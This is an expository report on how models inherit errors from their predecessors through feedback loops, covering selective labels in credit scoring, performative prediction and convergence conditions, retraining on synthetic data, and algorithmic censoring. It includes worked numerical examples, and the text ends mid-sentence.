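# Models trained on outcomes and labels that earlier models shaped

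## How a model comes to learn from its predecessor's decisions

Organisations often collect training data for a new model while an earlier one is in use. A bank trains its new credit model on loans that the old one approved. A streaming service trains its recommender on clicks, and viewers could click only on what the previous recommender showed them. Developers of language models gather text from the web, some of which earlier language models generated. In each case, the earlier model's errors can reach the later one through the data without anyone intending it.

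In this report, the *predecessor* is the deployed model whose decisions or outputs shaped the data, and the *successor* is the model later trained on that data. A *generation* is one round of training, deployment and data collection. A *label* is the answer a model learns to predict, such as a recorded repayment, a click or a human judgement. A *feedback loop* is the cycle in which a model's outputs shape the data that the next model trains on.

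### One lender, two generations

A lender that makes small consumer loans, for example, starts with a file of past loans. Each row contains facts about the borrower (the features) and a label, either repaid or defaulted. The lender fits a model *f* to these rows. For a new applicant with features *x*, the model returns *f*(*x*), an estimate of the probability of default. The lender picks a threshold *τ* and approves everyone for whom *f*(*x*) ≤ *τ*. Months later, when the approved borrowers have repaid or fallen behind, the lender adds their outcomes to the file. It has features for the refused applicants but no labels, because they had no loan to repay. The lender then trains a successor on the labelled rows and uses it on the next applicants.

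Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated this cycle over 500 rounds of applications. They also had records from Monedo, a micro-lender in Spain, which show that a successor trained on ordinary approvals can learn from much lower-risk borrowers than the applicants it will have to judge. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the ordinary way, 39% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random.

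In the simulation, the researchers knew how refused applicants would have repaid, so they could make a comparison that no real lender can. They trained one model on approved applicants alone and another on all applicants. On average, the share of bad loans among those the first model would approve was about six percentage points higher than among those the second would approve.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, put the general case into one line. If *p*ₜ is the distribution of the data at step *t*, then

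*p*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ(*p*ₜ),

where the mapping *D*ₜ bundles together everything that happens in between: sampling the training data, fitting the model and giving its predictions to users. Textbook learning theory usually assumes that the data come from a source the model cannot touch. Here the source at each step depends on the model from the step before.

### Four routes into the data

The predecessor determined which outcomes are visible in the lender's file. Statisticians call labels selective when outcomes exist only for cases that received a certain decision. The pattern also occurs well outside credit. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that a hiring algorithm learns only about the skills of candidates the firm hired, and that a predictive policing system registers crime only in the neighbourhoods that officers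 patrol.

A prediction can also change the outcome before anyone records it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with influenza. A risk model predicts high risk in an unvaccinated population, and a vaccination campaign follows. Analysts then fit a new model to the next season's records, find little influenza, and might conclude that vaccination is no longer needed. Every label in those records is accurate, but "risk" means something different in each model. The first model estimated people's risk when nobody had acted on a score, while the new one estimates their risk after people have acted on the first model's scores.

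When people assign the labels, the predecessor can influence their choices. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators classified tweets while seeing a model's suggested labels. They corrected many suggestions for certain types of tweet, so they did not simply defer to the model. But the paper warns that if a model keeps updating on an annotator's own answers, the annotator may reinforce its predictions. People who make decisions can be just as open to influence. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), participants in hiring experiments who worked with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. Such choices can end up in the data for a later model.

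In the most direct route, the predecessor writes the label or the text itself, with no borrower, patient or annotator involved. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a language model generates a set of synthetic biographies, researchers train a fresh copy of the starting model on them, and that copy generates the next set. For comparison, they keep training another model on only the human-written biographies. Long chains of this kind can end in model collapse, in which the output loses rare content and then quality.

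One system may affect its successor's training data in several ways at once. A lender that refuses its riskiest applicants never sees whether they would have repaid. If it also charges the next riskiest a higher interest rate, it makes their loans harder to repay and so changes the outcomes it records.

### From a warning to a classification

Parts of the problem are old. Kozodoi and colleagues trace the statistical treatment of non-random samples back to the economist James Heckman, who in 1979 proposed a model that estimates the outcome and the selection process together. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues at Google listed hidden feedback loops among the dangers of running machine learning systems in a 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean the maintenance that quick work makes necessary later.

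*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, the longer paper that Sculley, Holt and colleagues published in 2015, became the standard reference. It calls a loop direct when a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and hidden when two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one program might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Improving either program changes what visitors click, and so changes the other's data. The two systems can belong to different companies, as in the paper's example of two investment firms whose stock-market models react to each other's trades, so that a bug in one model can affect the other. The paper also notes that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when engineers update a model infrequently.

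Researchers then studied the problem with proofs and simulations. In 2018, Ensign and colleagues showed that if a city allocates police only in proportion to the crime that police discover, every officer eventually goes to the area whose crime rate was slightly higher at the start (recounted in Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*). In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

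Pagan and colleagues then sorted the feedback loops by which part of the pipeline the decision affects. In their scheme, a person with some real, relevant attribute, such as the ability to repay a loan, enters the system. The system observes features that are imperfect proxies for that attribute. A model turns the features into a prediction, a rule turns the prediction into a decision, and an outcome follows. The decision can feed back into any stage except the computation of the prediction itself, which gives five loops.

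| Loop | What the decision alters | Example | Effect on the successor's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Indirect: whole cases go missing, features and labels together |
| Individual | The person's real attributes | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Indirect: later labels describe a changed person |
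| Feature | The observed features | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | None directly: the inputs change |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | Only approved applicants acquire a repayment record | Direct: it determines which labels exist |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Direct: it changes the label's value |

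The model loop and the outcome loop therefore matter most for inherited error. Both terms are still in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) repeats the definitions, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) builds its literature review around the model loop. The scheme was designed for systems that make decisions about people, and it fits less well when a model sways an annotator or writes text that a later model trains on. The outcome loop is the closest match for these two cases because the earlier model changes the recorded answer in both, but that answer doesn't record a real-world event.

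A feedback loop does not always do harm. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation provided new, accurate information about what the users liked, so the feature loop gradually removed the bias.

### Copied, preserved and growing errors

Once an error has entered the data it can have several fates, and they call for different remedies.

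An error is *copied* when the predecessor's mistake remains in the training data as a correct answer. If a model labels a sarcastic review as praise and nobody corrects it, the successor learns that such reviews are praise. Copied errors do not necessarily grow with each generation. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that language models trained afresh on their predecessor's outputs mostly did not exaggerate its traits. Each round of imitation loses a little of the original behaviour. When a trait did grow, changing the random seed generally stopped the growth. But traits could easily grow when the researchers kept training the same model, generation after generation, to favour its predecessor's behaviour.

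An error is *preserved* when the loop never produces the evidence that would correct it. If the lender's model underestimates a group's risk, the lender approves them, the loans go bad, and the successor learns from the defaults. If the model overestimates the risk, the lender rejects them and never sees whether they would have repaid, so the successor lacks the labels that would correct the error. Pagan and colleagues produced a mild version in another of their recommender simulations, where the system learned about a user's interest only after recommending the item. Predictions quickly became accurate for the group that received many recommendations but stayed poor for much longer in the other group. They eventually improved there because noise in the features happened to make the system recommend the item to a few members of the neglected group, whose responses supplied the missing labels.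 A lender with a strict threshold and clean data would not make such accidental approvals, so its error would persist.

An error grows when each generation of models adds to it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this by simulating a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death for a patient who would have survived with treatment, and the doctors believe it and switch to palliative care, the patient dies and the record appears to confirm the prediction. Using data from about 31,000 real hospital stays, the researchers changed such false alarms into recorded deaths and retrained the model on the altered data. The false positive rate started at 0.2, meaning that the model predicted death for a fifth of the patients who survived, and rose as the updates continued. When the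 researchers replayed the records year by year, a model trained on the earliest data and never updated did better than one they kept retraining, although regular retraining would have been better without the feedback loop.

The size of that effect depends a good deal on the assumptions. In the main runs, the doctors always follow the model and every false alarm ends in a death, which is a worst case. When the researchers made the simulated doctors more sceptical, the effect shrank considerably. The simulation does establish a mechanism by which false positives create positive labels, and those labels create more false positives. Whether such growth levels off depends largely on how strongly the model influences its data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) summarizes earlier results showing that repeated retraining settles at a fixed point if this influence is small.

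### Why the tests can look fine

Developers normally check a model on test data that they kept out of training. This guards against a model that has memorised its examples, but it offers little protection here if earlier models shaped the test data as well as the training data.

When an error is copied, the test label contains the same mistake, so the successor scores a point for repeating it. When an error is preserved, the people it harms are missing from the test data. Kozodoi and colleagues measured the effect of such missing data in a simulation. Judged on previously accepted applicants, the model seemed likely to approve a portfolio with about 1.4% bad loans, but on a representative sample of applicants the figure was about 21%. Adam and colleagues explained in 2022 that when an error grows, the model comes to predict its own past outputs, and its performance on the recorded labels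 looks stable or improved while its performance on the true labels declines. Hospitals often run a new model in a "silent trial" first, hiding its predictions from clinicians, but this cannot reveal the problem either, because hidden predictions don't affect treatment.

Clean test data help if the metric can detect the problem. In the 2020 intensive-care simulation, the feedback loop did not affect the test labels, but a common metric, the AUC, still did not reveal the problem. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Retraining had made the model wrongly predict death for more and more survivors, but it had left the order of the patients roughly unchanged, and the AUC depends only on that order. Averages can also hide problems. In an image-classification experiment in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), the training set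 grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds, with the current model labelling half of the new images in one version and 80% in another. The extra data raised overall accuracy by 2.4 and 1.6 percentage points respectively, while the models' tendency to answer "dog" too often grew steadily worse.

The loop can also make a good model look bad. If a hospital's risk score prompts doctors to intervene and the patients recover, the score's warnings look like false alarms in the records. Liley and colleagues proved that measured performance can fall from one generation to the next even when the fitting method has improved, and they warned that a hospital might therefore keep an old score when a better one was available.

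## When repeated retraining corrects an error and when it enlarges it

Retraining removed an early bias from one of Pagan and colleagues' simulated recommenders, but it made Adam and colleagues' intensive-care model worse. The theory of performative prediction covers both outcomes. It gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges and describes the errors that remain when it does.

### Stable points

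Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Training picks the θ with the smallest average loss, which measures how far the predictions miss. If developers always train on data from the latest deployment, then

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on *D*(θₜ).

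This is *repeated risk minimization*, and a *stable point* is a model that it leaves unchanged.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ. A forecaster who starts at 0.7 finds that heads come up 74% of the time. Raising the forecast to 0.74 pushes the frequency to 74.8%, and with further updates the two converge at 0.75. The final forecast is exactly right, but it also helped produce the frequency it predicts.

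A stable point may not have the lowest possible loss. If the forecaster announced 0.83, heads would come up only 77% of the time, but the squared error would be slightly lower than at 0.75 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest loss on its own data *performatively optimal*, and ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers. Data collected at a stable point give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists.

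### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when three quantities are in the right proportion.

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance *r*, the data distribution moves by at most ε*r*. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
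- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl without a flat floor, so it has one lowest point.
- *Smoothness*, *L*, limits how much a change in the data can tilt that bowl.

Suppose two candidate models differ by *r*. The data they produce differ by at most ε*r*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *L*ε*r*. In a bowl with curvature γ, such a tilt moves the lowest point by at most *L*ε*r*/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most

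ρ = ε*L*/γ.

If ρ is below 1, retraining has a single stable point and approaches it wherever it starts. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to that point by a factor of about a thousand.

The paper shows that all three assumptions are needed by constructing, for each one, a loop that fails to converge without it. For instance, if the loss has no curvature, retraining can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data.

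A decision threshold can break the sensitivity assumption, because a tiny change in a score may change the decision and therefore the outcome. For example, a school might predict each student's risk of dropping out and offer help if the prediction is at least 0.5. If help always works and students without it always drop out, a prediction of 0 leads to a dropout, so the retrained model predicts 1. That prediction triggers help, the next students stay, and the model returns to 0. Perdomo and colleagues use the same alternating sequence, without the school example, to show that a stable point may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduation changes abruptly at the cutoff for intervention.

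### Mixing models when feedback is strong

Strong feedback can make a stable model hard to find even without a jump. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting an institution choose at random among several models. They call the mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that the successive models from any such algorithm form a stable mixture, up to an error that shrinks with time. The proof makes no assumption about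 how people respond to predictions.

Training on all the data so far, instead of only the latest batch, can be enough to stabilize a model's predictions. In the school example, this gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. But about half the students still drop out, whereas a constant prediction of 1 would have got help to everyone.

Stability can also take many deployments to reach. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm needs roughly *d* log(1/η) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters and η is the gap from stability that the developers will accept. With the earlier method, the number of deployments grew as a power of 1/η.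 A matching lower bound shows that little improvement is possible for worst-case responses and high accuracy.

This makes the method plausible for a credit scorecard with twenty weights. A neural network with billions of parameters would need too many deployments, and its loss is not convex, as the proof requires. When feedback is weak enough that ρ ≤ 1, the institution can average the parameters of the mixture and use the result as a single stable model.

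### A signal that the model cannot change

Hardt handles strong feedback differently, by assuming that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Take a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video *x*. Let *f*\*(*x*) be the video's quality and α its influence on watch time. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which adds β times the current prediction *f*ₜ(*x*). The average watch time in the records is then

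α*f*\*(*x*) + β*f*ₜ(*x*).

The platform trains the successor to minimise squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, a common technique called regularization. For each video, training chooses the number *a* that minimises

(*a* − [α*f*\*(*x*) + β*f*ₜ(*x*)])² + δ*a*²,

where δ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + δ)*a* = α*f*\*(*x*) + β*f*ₜ(*x*), and so

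*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ) / (1 + δ).

A prediction that retraining leaves unchanged must satisfy this equation with the same *f* on both sides, which gives

*f* = α*f*\* / (1 + δ − β).

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from this fixed point by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from any starting point if |β| < 1 + δ.

Suppose visitors would watch a video for one minute if predictions had no influence (α*f*\* = 1), and the first model predicts three minutes.

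| Feedback β | Penalty δ | Next three predictions | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5, 2.25, 2.13 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 4.6, 6.52, 8.82 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.07, 3.12, 3.16 | Settles at 3.33 |

In the first row, retraining removes the earlier model's error, and the prediction would also have reached 2 minutes from a start of 0 or 100. But the video's own appeal accounts for only one of those minutes, and the feedback permanently adds the other. You can't detect this inflation with fresh data, because once the model predicts 2 minutes, visitors do watch for 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 minutes.

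The penalty stops the predictions from growing without limit, but it makes the model permanently underestimate the watch time it helps to create. In the last row, the model settles on a prediction of 3.33 minutes, while visitors watch for 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5 minutes.

Feedback can also be negative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends a fast road and so fills it with cars. In Hardt's equation, β is then negative, and successive predictions alternate above and below the fixed point. They still converge if the feedback is weak enough.

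### Recovering the signal

The inflation may not matter to a platform that only ranks videos. If β is the same for every video, the signals at the fixed point are all multiplied by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Hardt therefore concludes that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its scale.

A penalty can change the ranking when feedback varies between items. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and a β of 0.5, while video B has a signal of 1.2 and a β of 0.1. Without a penalty, A settles at 2 and B at 1.33, so A ranks higher despite its weaker signal. With a penalty of δ = 2, A settles at 0.40 and B at 0.41, so B ranks narrowly higher. A strong penalty makes differences in feedback matter less, but it also shrinks all predictions.

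Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate the feedback and remove it. In the first row of the table, the predictions are 3, 2.5 and 2.25, so they fall by 0.5 and then by 0.25. The ratio of the two steps is 0.5, which equals β when there is no penalty. Subtracting 0.5 × 3 from the second prediction leaves the original signal of 1. The calculation also works in the second row, where the loop diverges. It requires the signal and the feedback to stay constant over those rounds. If viewers' tastes change, the ratio reflects both that change and the feedback.

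When only the ranking matters, developers can also rescale the whole set of predictions to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proves that this leads to the right direction under any amount of uniform positive feedback, unless the first model points exactly the wrong way. Progress can be slow. If display accounts for 90% of the influence on clicks and quality for 10%, a measure of the angle between the predictions and the signal shrinks by at least a tenth each round. At that minimum pace, it takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

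### When the assumptions fail

Hardt's favorable result depends on the stable signal. If that signal is zero, β is 1, and there is no penalty, each model reproduces its predecessor and an initial error never fades. The signal can also be stable but wrong. If human reviewers consistently underrate one group of applicants, and the model doesn't affect their ratings, *f*\* includes that prejudice and retraining would converge to it.

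Another assumption is common support, meaning that every kind of case must keep appearing in the data, although the model may change how often. A video that the platform shows to a few people still provides evidence about its quality, but if nobody sees it, the model has no average watch time to learn from.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can fail when a lender never observes the outcomes of rejected applicants. In its counterexample, every applicant would repay. One group makes up 90% of applicants and the other 10%, and the model has a single non-negative parameter that raises the smaller group's score by as much as it lowers the larger group's. If the lender observed everyone's outcomes, training would set the parameter to zero and the model would treat the groups alike. But if the parameter starts at any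 positive value, the lender accepts only the smaller group, sees that they all repay, and raises the parameter to its maximum when it retrains. No applicant changes in response to the model, so the error comes entirely from the missing labels.

Their remedy is to train on a pessimistic estimate for rejected applicants. The lender uses similar people it accepted in the past to estimate a range for each person's probability of repayment, then penalises the model according to an upper bound on the loss within that range. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this came closer to the stable model than the other methods that lacked rejected applicants' outcomes. Adding data from earlier deployments to the latest data barely improved on using accepted applicants alone. But the pessimistic method requires the lender to know how quickly repayment probabilities can change between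 similar applicants, which it cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. The researchers also tested an estimate based on a small group accepted at random.

The equations so far also assume enough data to make sampling noise negligible. In practice, each batch adds noise to the predictions, and that noise passes to the next generation multiplied by β/(1 + δ). If that factor is 0.9 and each round adds independent noise of the same size, the loop is stable, but the variance of its predictions still builds up to about five times what one round contributes.

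Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on finite samples brings a model close to a stable point, but their guarantee requires very large samples. With ten-dimensional data, halving the permitted distance from that point multiplies the required sample about a thousandfold. The guarantees for gradient descent that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review require only about four times as many samples for the same halving.

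### Mixing human and model data

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on their predecessors' text. Let *P*\* be the distribution of the next word in human text, *P*ₜ the current model's distribution, and λ the share of the new training data that the model wrote. A successor that fits this mixture perfectly has the distribution

*P*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)*P*\* + λ*P*ₜ.

Each round of retraining multiplies the model's gap from human text by λ, the synthetic share of the training data, so even 10% human text eventually brings the model back to human text. This mixing causes no lasting inflation because the human and synthetic shares add up to one. In the video example, inflation lasted because the feedback was added to the full signal instead of replacing part of it.

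If developers keep all the old data and add fixed amounts of human and synthetic text each round, the gap closes more slowly. When half of every addition is human, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds. If all new text is synthetic, the equations predict that the model does not change. The equations cannot account for model collapse caused by finite samples, because they assume a perfect fit to unlimited data.

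They also assume that the model's output is a faithful sample of what it learned. *Data Feedback Loops*, by Taori and Hashimoto, examines what happens when it isn't. In the paper's setting, each round adds *m* examples labeled by humans and *k* labeled by the current model. Developers then train a new model on everything collected so far. The kinds of input stay the same, so only the labels can drift.

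The effect of retraining depends on how the model labels ambiguous examples. Suppose 70% of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A classifier that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse. If half the labels in the next dataset come from this classifier and half from people, the recorded share of nurses is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities would label a random 70% of the workers as nurses, and the share would stay at 70%.

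Sampling makes more individual mistakes. Random answers in the correct proportions are right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always answering "nurse" is right 70% of the time but does more damage to the dataset.

Taori and Hashimoto's 2022 preprint calls a training method *consistently calibrated* if its models reproduce a chosen statistic of their training data, such as the share of nurses, to within a small error *e* on average. This must hold whatever the labels are, because the loop keeps changing them. The 2023 version of the paper renames the property "uniform faithfulness". If the error doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the bias relative to human labels never exceeds

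*e*(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

Suppose each round adds *m* human labels and *k* labels from the previous model, and the bias has settled at *b*. A share *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the data carries the previous model's bias, and training adds at most *e*. So *b* is at most *e* + *bk*/(*m* + *k*), which simplifies to *b* ≤ *e*(*m* + *k*)/*m*. If the model supplies half the new labels, the bias can reach at most twice the error of a single round. The factor is 5 when the model supplies 80% of the labels and 20 when it supplies 95%. With no new human labels, the bound sets no limit on the bias.

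### Three experiments

The first was the image-classification experiment in which the models' tendency to answer "dog" too often increased. Half the images were dogs, and the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the labels and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Both results were within the bound. The effect was much smaller than the nurse example might suggest for a classifier that always gives its most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto's explanation is that image classifiers trained until they fit their data almost perfectly tend to behave like samplers on ambiguous cases, as other researchers had conjectured.

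The second experiment was much less stable. Models labelled the people and objects in photographs of activities such as cooking. In activities where the dataset leaned female, 70% of the labels were female, but the first model answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied half. In activities that leaned male, the male share rose in the same way. The bound did not help predict the exact level, because 70% plus twice the initial 20-point error is more than 100%. Most of the distortion was present before any feedback, but the loop added another five to seven points and put the first model's exaggeration into the data.

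In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences, some of them toxic. Models wrote 80% of the new completions. One version used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most probable candidates. The other used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole continuation. The researchers counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the bound. Toxicity stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. The original text was 23% toxic, so retraining with beam search enlarged the error, although most developers would prefer the lower toxicity.

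Taori and Hashimoto then trained the beam-search model for five times as long, deliberately overfitting it to make it behave more like a sampler. The final number of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, scoring 0.26 instead of 0.35 on the paper's measure, and the model's rate of repeating memorised training text rose from 11% to 25%.

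## Why outcomes are missing for rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues showed with a counterexample that a lender that retrains only on the loans it granted can end up far from the right model, even if no applicant changes their behavior in response to its scores. This happens because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

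*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) stated the problem formally, with bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. The problem persists with newer systems. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

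### Missing at random and missing not at random

Let *X* be an applicant's recorded features and *y* the outcome, and let *a* equal 1 if the lender accepted the applicant and 0 if it did not. Kozodoi and colleagues use these symbols to set out the standard types of missing label. If a lender approved people by lottery, the labels would be *missing completely at random*:

P(*a* | *X*, *y*) = P(*a*).

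Lenders seldom do that. Labels are *missing at random* if

P(*a* | *X*, *y*) = P(*a* | *X*),

which means that the recorded features fully explain who has a label. The name is misleading, because the lender's choices needn't be random at all. A lender that always follows its scorecard, and keeps every feature the scorecard used, meets this condition however strict it is. Labels are *missing not at random* if

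P(*a* | *X*, *y*) ≠ P(*a* | *X*),

so that unrecorded factors tied to repayment also influenced the decision.

A manual override is enough to break the missing-at-random condition. Kozodoi and colleagues mention staff who reject applicants with a County Court Judgment, an English court order over an unpaid debt, even though the scorecard approved them. Suppose 100 applicants have identical recorded features, but 20 of them have a judgment that those features don't include. Half of those 20 would default, compared with 10% of the other 80. Staff reject the 20, so the recorded default rate is 10%, while the true rate for all 100 is 18%. A successor model used without the staff's check would predict a 10% default rate and approve all 100.

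Deleting a column can also make labels missing not at random. Suppose an old scorecard used a feature that predicts repayment, and a new privacy rule then forbids the lender to use it. While the data included that feature, the labels were missing at random because the feature explained the old approvals. Once the column is deleted, the labels are missing not at random, even though the loans and their outcomes haven't changed.

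Lenders usually can't tell whether outcomes are missing at random or not at random, because testing this would require data on factors they didn't record. Kozodoi and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume outcomes are missing at random if the lender has documented every change to its approval policy. A French paper, *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019), considers it most plausible that they are missing not at random, because advisers use helpful information about customers that is never included in the model's features. Both may be right about different lenders, since branch banks have many more advisers than automated online lenders.

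Statisticians can sometimes use a *shadow variable* to correct for labels that are missing not at random. A shadow variable is a recorded feature that helps to predict repayment but has no influence on acceptance once repayment and the other features are known. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable in it, nor in a second, much larger application. Shadow variables are hard to find in lending because lenders use whatever features predict repayment, and a feature used to decide acceptance can't be a shadow variable.

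### Why pessimistic errors last longer

Suppose 90% of a group of applicants would repay, and the lender requires a repayment rate of at least 80%. By bad luck, only six of its first ten borrowers from the group repay. The lender now estimates a 60% repayment rate and stops lending to the group. It gets no more outcomes, so the estimate stays at 60% however often it retrains. Seven repayments would also have ended the lending, and a group like this has seven or fewer about 7% of the time, so a lender that made ten loans to each of many such groups would wrongly shut out about 7% of them.

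Now suppose that only 60% of a group would repay, but nine of the first ten borrowers do, so the lender keeps lending. Of the next ten borrowers, six repay on average, which brings the record to 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the lender stops. Its estimate is still too high, but its decision is now correct. It lost money on about four more defaults before it stopped. The pessimistic error also costs money, in profits the lender never earned, but that loss doesn't appear in its accounts.

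Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out when a lender in this position should stop lending. Each repaid loan earns 1 − *c* and each default costs *c*, so the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of *c*. With *c* = 0.8, a loan to the 90% group earns 0.1 on average. If the lender values each successive applicant at 99% of the one before, the group is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 in total, equal to the profit on fifty repaid loans, so some early losses are worth risking. Wei proves that under the best policy, the lender accepts a lower observed repayment rate when it has seen few outcomes and becomes stricter as they accumulate. If results are poor enough, the lender eventually stops lending, and its estimate no longer changes. Even the best policy will therefore sometimes shut out a good group permanently.

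The asymmetry disappears if the lender keeps accepting a few applicants from every group. Wei shows that this is the best policy for a lender that cares only about its average return over an endless series of applicants, because the cost of learning is then negligible. A lender may also correct a pessimistic error by accident, for example by lowering its threshold for an unrelated reason.

In other settings the asymmetry is reversed, because the errors that persist are those that lead to whichever decision produces no label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports warrant investigation, and only the investigated reports have data on whether the child was later placed outside the home. An investigation can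 expose a model's overestimate of the risk to a child, but when the model underestimates the risk, nobody investigates and the error goes uncorrected.

### Groups that never enter the data

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, give a formal account of persistent denial by a lender that retrains in every period. The system *censors* applicants with features *x* if every model from some period onwards refuses them:

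*ŷ*ₖ(*x*) = −1 for all *k* = *t*, …, *T*,

where −1 stands for refusal and *T* is the last period in which the system operates. The term comes from survival analysis, where a censored outcome is one that researchers did not get to observe.

A censored group might have defaulted if given loans, so censoring is not always a mistake, but the lender has no way to find out. Chien and colleagues note that about 26 million people in the United States are "credit invisible", meaning they have no credit history. Lenders refuse them for that reason, so they cannot build one.

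The paper describes four causes. The initial data may leave out a group's successful borrowers, as happened where American lenders had refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. A lender may tighten its threshold once, for instance during a recession, and lose a group from all later training data. A feature may change its meaning, as when homeowners no longer have to disclose that they own a home. Finally, the labels may be noisy. In the paper's example, 70 of 100 people in a group would repay, but the records wrongly list 40% of those repayments as defaults. That leaves 42 recorded repayments, so a model with a 50% threshold refuses the whole group.

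Standard tests can make a model trained on skewed data look better than a sound one. In one simulation, a lender's initial data contained none of one group's successful borrowers, and the lender refused that group in every period. Its model had an AUC of 0.811 on the data it had collected, compared with 0.795 for a lender that started from representative data. On an unbiased sample, the AUCs were 0.660 and 0.756, respectively.

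Chien and colleagues tested two safeguards over 12 periods, with 100 new applicants in each. The censored group made up 15% of applicants. One safeguard was to approve 1% of refused applicants at random. The other was *recourse*, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to get approval. The system looks for the change *a* that would

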